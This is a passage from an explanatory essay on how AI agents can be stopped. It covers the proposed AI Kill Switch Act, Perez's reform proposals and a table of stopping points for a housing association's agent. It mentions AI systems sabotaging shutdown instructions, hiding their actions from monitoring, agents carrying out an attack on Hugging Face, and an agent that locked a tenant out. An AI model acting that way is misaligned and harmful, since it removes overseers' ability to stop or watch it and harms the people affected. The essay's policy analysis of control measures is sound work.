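The AI Kill Switch Act would give such orders a statutory basis. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. When Perez completed his article on 4 October, the bill was in a House subcommittee and Moran was its only cosponsor.

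According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, are offered to outside users and earn the company at least $500 million a year. The company would have to be able to block accounts, slow the system down, disable individual capabilities or shut everything down.

The secretary of homeland security could order such measures after a "covered incident". Examples include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended conduct. The order would have to be proportionate. The company would carry it out, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had complied.

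This would clearly improve on the June directive, because it names the grounds for a stop and allows partial stops. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and get a decision within five days, though the order would stay in force meanwhile. But Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting.

As Anadolu describes it, the bill also probably would not have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, an unreleased prototype with no outside users. Even if it had, the secretary would have needed to know which company to send the order to, and OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

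Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), an opinion piece, argues against the bill. Companies could face fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating an emergency order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that the government could use the law quickly against an intrusion, and the delays over Hugging Face support his doubt. He also thinks officials are far more likely to misuse the power, and that companies would meet the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. The risk of misuse is real, but the June directive shows that the government can already stop a model without this law, on vaguer grounds and with fewer safeguards.

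### Perez's reforms and the cost of stopping wrongly

Perez wants the law to require whoever controls each stopping point to keep a working means of halting the agent there. Before deployment, the companies involved would have to agree on a joint plan for stopping it. In an emergency, a public authority could order cloud companies, model hosts and the services that connect agents to their tools to interrupt a specified activity. Each order would have to give reasons, state the conditions for restarting, limit disruption to other users, and expire after a short period unless renewed.

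He also wants regulation to draw on what deployers and outside evaluators know. Deployers would see the provider's test records and report serious incidents to the provider and the authority at the same time, whereas the AI Act makes them tell the provider first. The authority would have to investigate any credible report from a deployer and decide by a deadline. Outside evaluators would have an enforceable right to inspect models and contest the developer's findings.

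Some attempts to stop an agent will fail, so Perez proposes delays before certain irreversible actions. A payment would wait before it settles, and a deleted file would stay recoverable. Essential records would have copies that the agent can't reach. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to provide a minimum service without AI. Physical equipment that an agent controls would need a manual stop that anyone present could use.

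The delays look the most worthwhile, since a deployer can introduce many of them without help from a cloud company or a regulator. Orders to infrastructure companies would be harder to use well. A cloud company that could not separate one agent from its other customers' programs would face the choice Anthropic faced in June, and might cut off every customer. The manual stop suits ovens and pumps but not locks, because anyone present could use it to open the door.

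Stopping the wrong thing, or stopping for too long, can be expensive. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the US government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the ban because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, but the government issued a second ban that had the same effect. Perez cites a study estimating that the ban eliminated roughly 60,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast, and nobody knows whether it prevented another blowout.

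Small misuses also add up. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. A false stop command to an agent could do more damage, as the stranger who used someone else's display name showed. Perez therefore wants software that the agent can't alter to verify who is giving a command and whether that person is allowed to give it.

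Such checks take time, so he keeps the open-access stop for dangers that a bystander can see and interrupt on the spot. He also wants prompt review for anyone affected by an emergency order, but he leaves open who should pay for a mistaken one.

### Where someone could stop the housing agent

The table applies the six stopping points to the housing association's agent and adds a seventh, the door of Flat 14.

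| Stopping point | Who could act | What would stop | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model's developer | New instructions from the model | Letters, payments and code changes already under way |
| The tools | The association, or the bank, email or lock company | One kind of action | Every other tool |
| The wrapper's server | Software company or its cloud host | The whole agent, until someone restarts it | Everything the agent had already changed |
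| The model's servers | Model's developer or its cloud host | The model's answers, probably for other customers too | The wrapper, with any actions in its queue |
| The chips | Chip maker, if it had built in a control | Everything running on those chips | The wrapper, on its own server |
| The electricity supply | Data centre or electricity company | All the computers in one building | The cancelled code, perhaps with damaged logs |
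| The door | Caretaker with a spare key | Nothing digital | The agent, still running |

Before noon on Friday, the association could most simply have stopped the agent by withdrawing its access to the locks, which would have taken minutes and required no phone calls. After noon, halting the agent at any of the first six points would have left the tenant outside, because the lock company's system had already deleted his code. Withdrawing access to the locks might have made things worse by preventing the agent from issuing a new code.

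The tenant and the caretaker knew they had agreed on Sunday, but neither could halt the agent or restore the code. The housing officer presumably could, but did not know about the agreement. An emergency number would have let the tenant or caretaker tell someone with authority over the locks, and it would have cost far less than a control in the chips.

A complete shutdown needs more care if the agent adjusts heating in thousands of homes. Switching it off on a freezing night, just after it had turned the radiators down, would leave the homes cold until someone noticed. The association should therefore withdraw the agent's access to payments, letters and locks at once, cancel any queued actions, set the heating to a safe fixed temperature, and only then shut down the wrapper.
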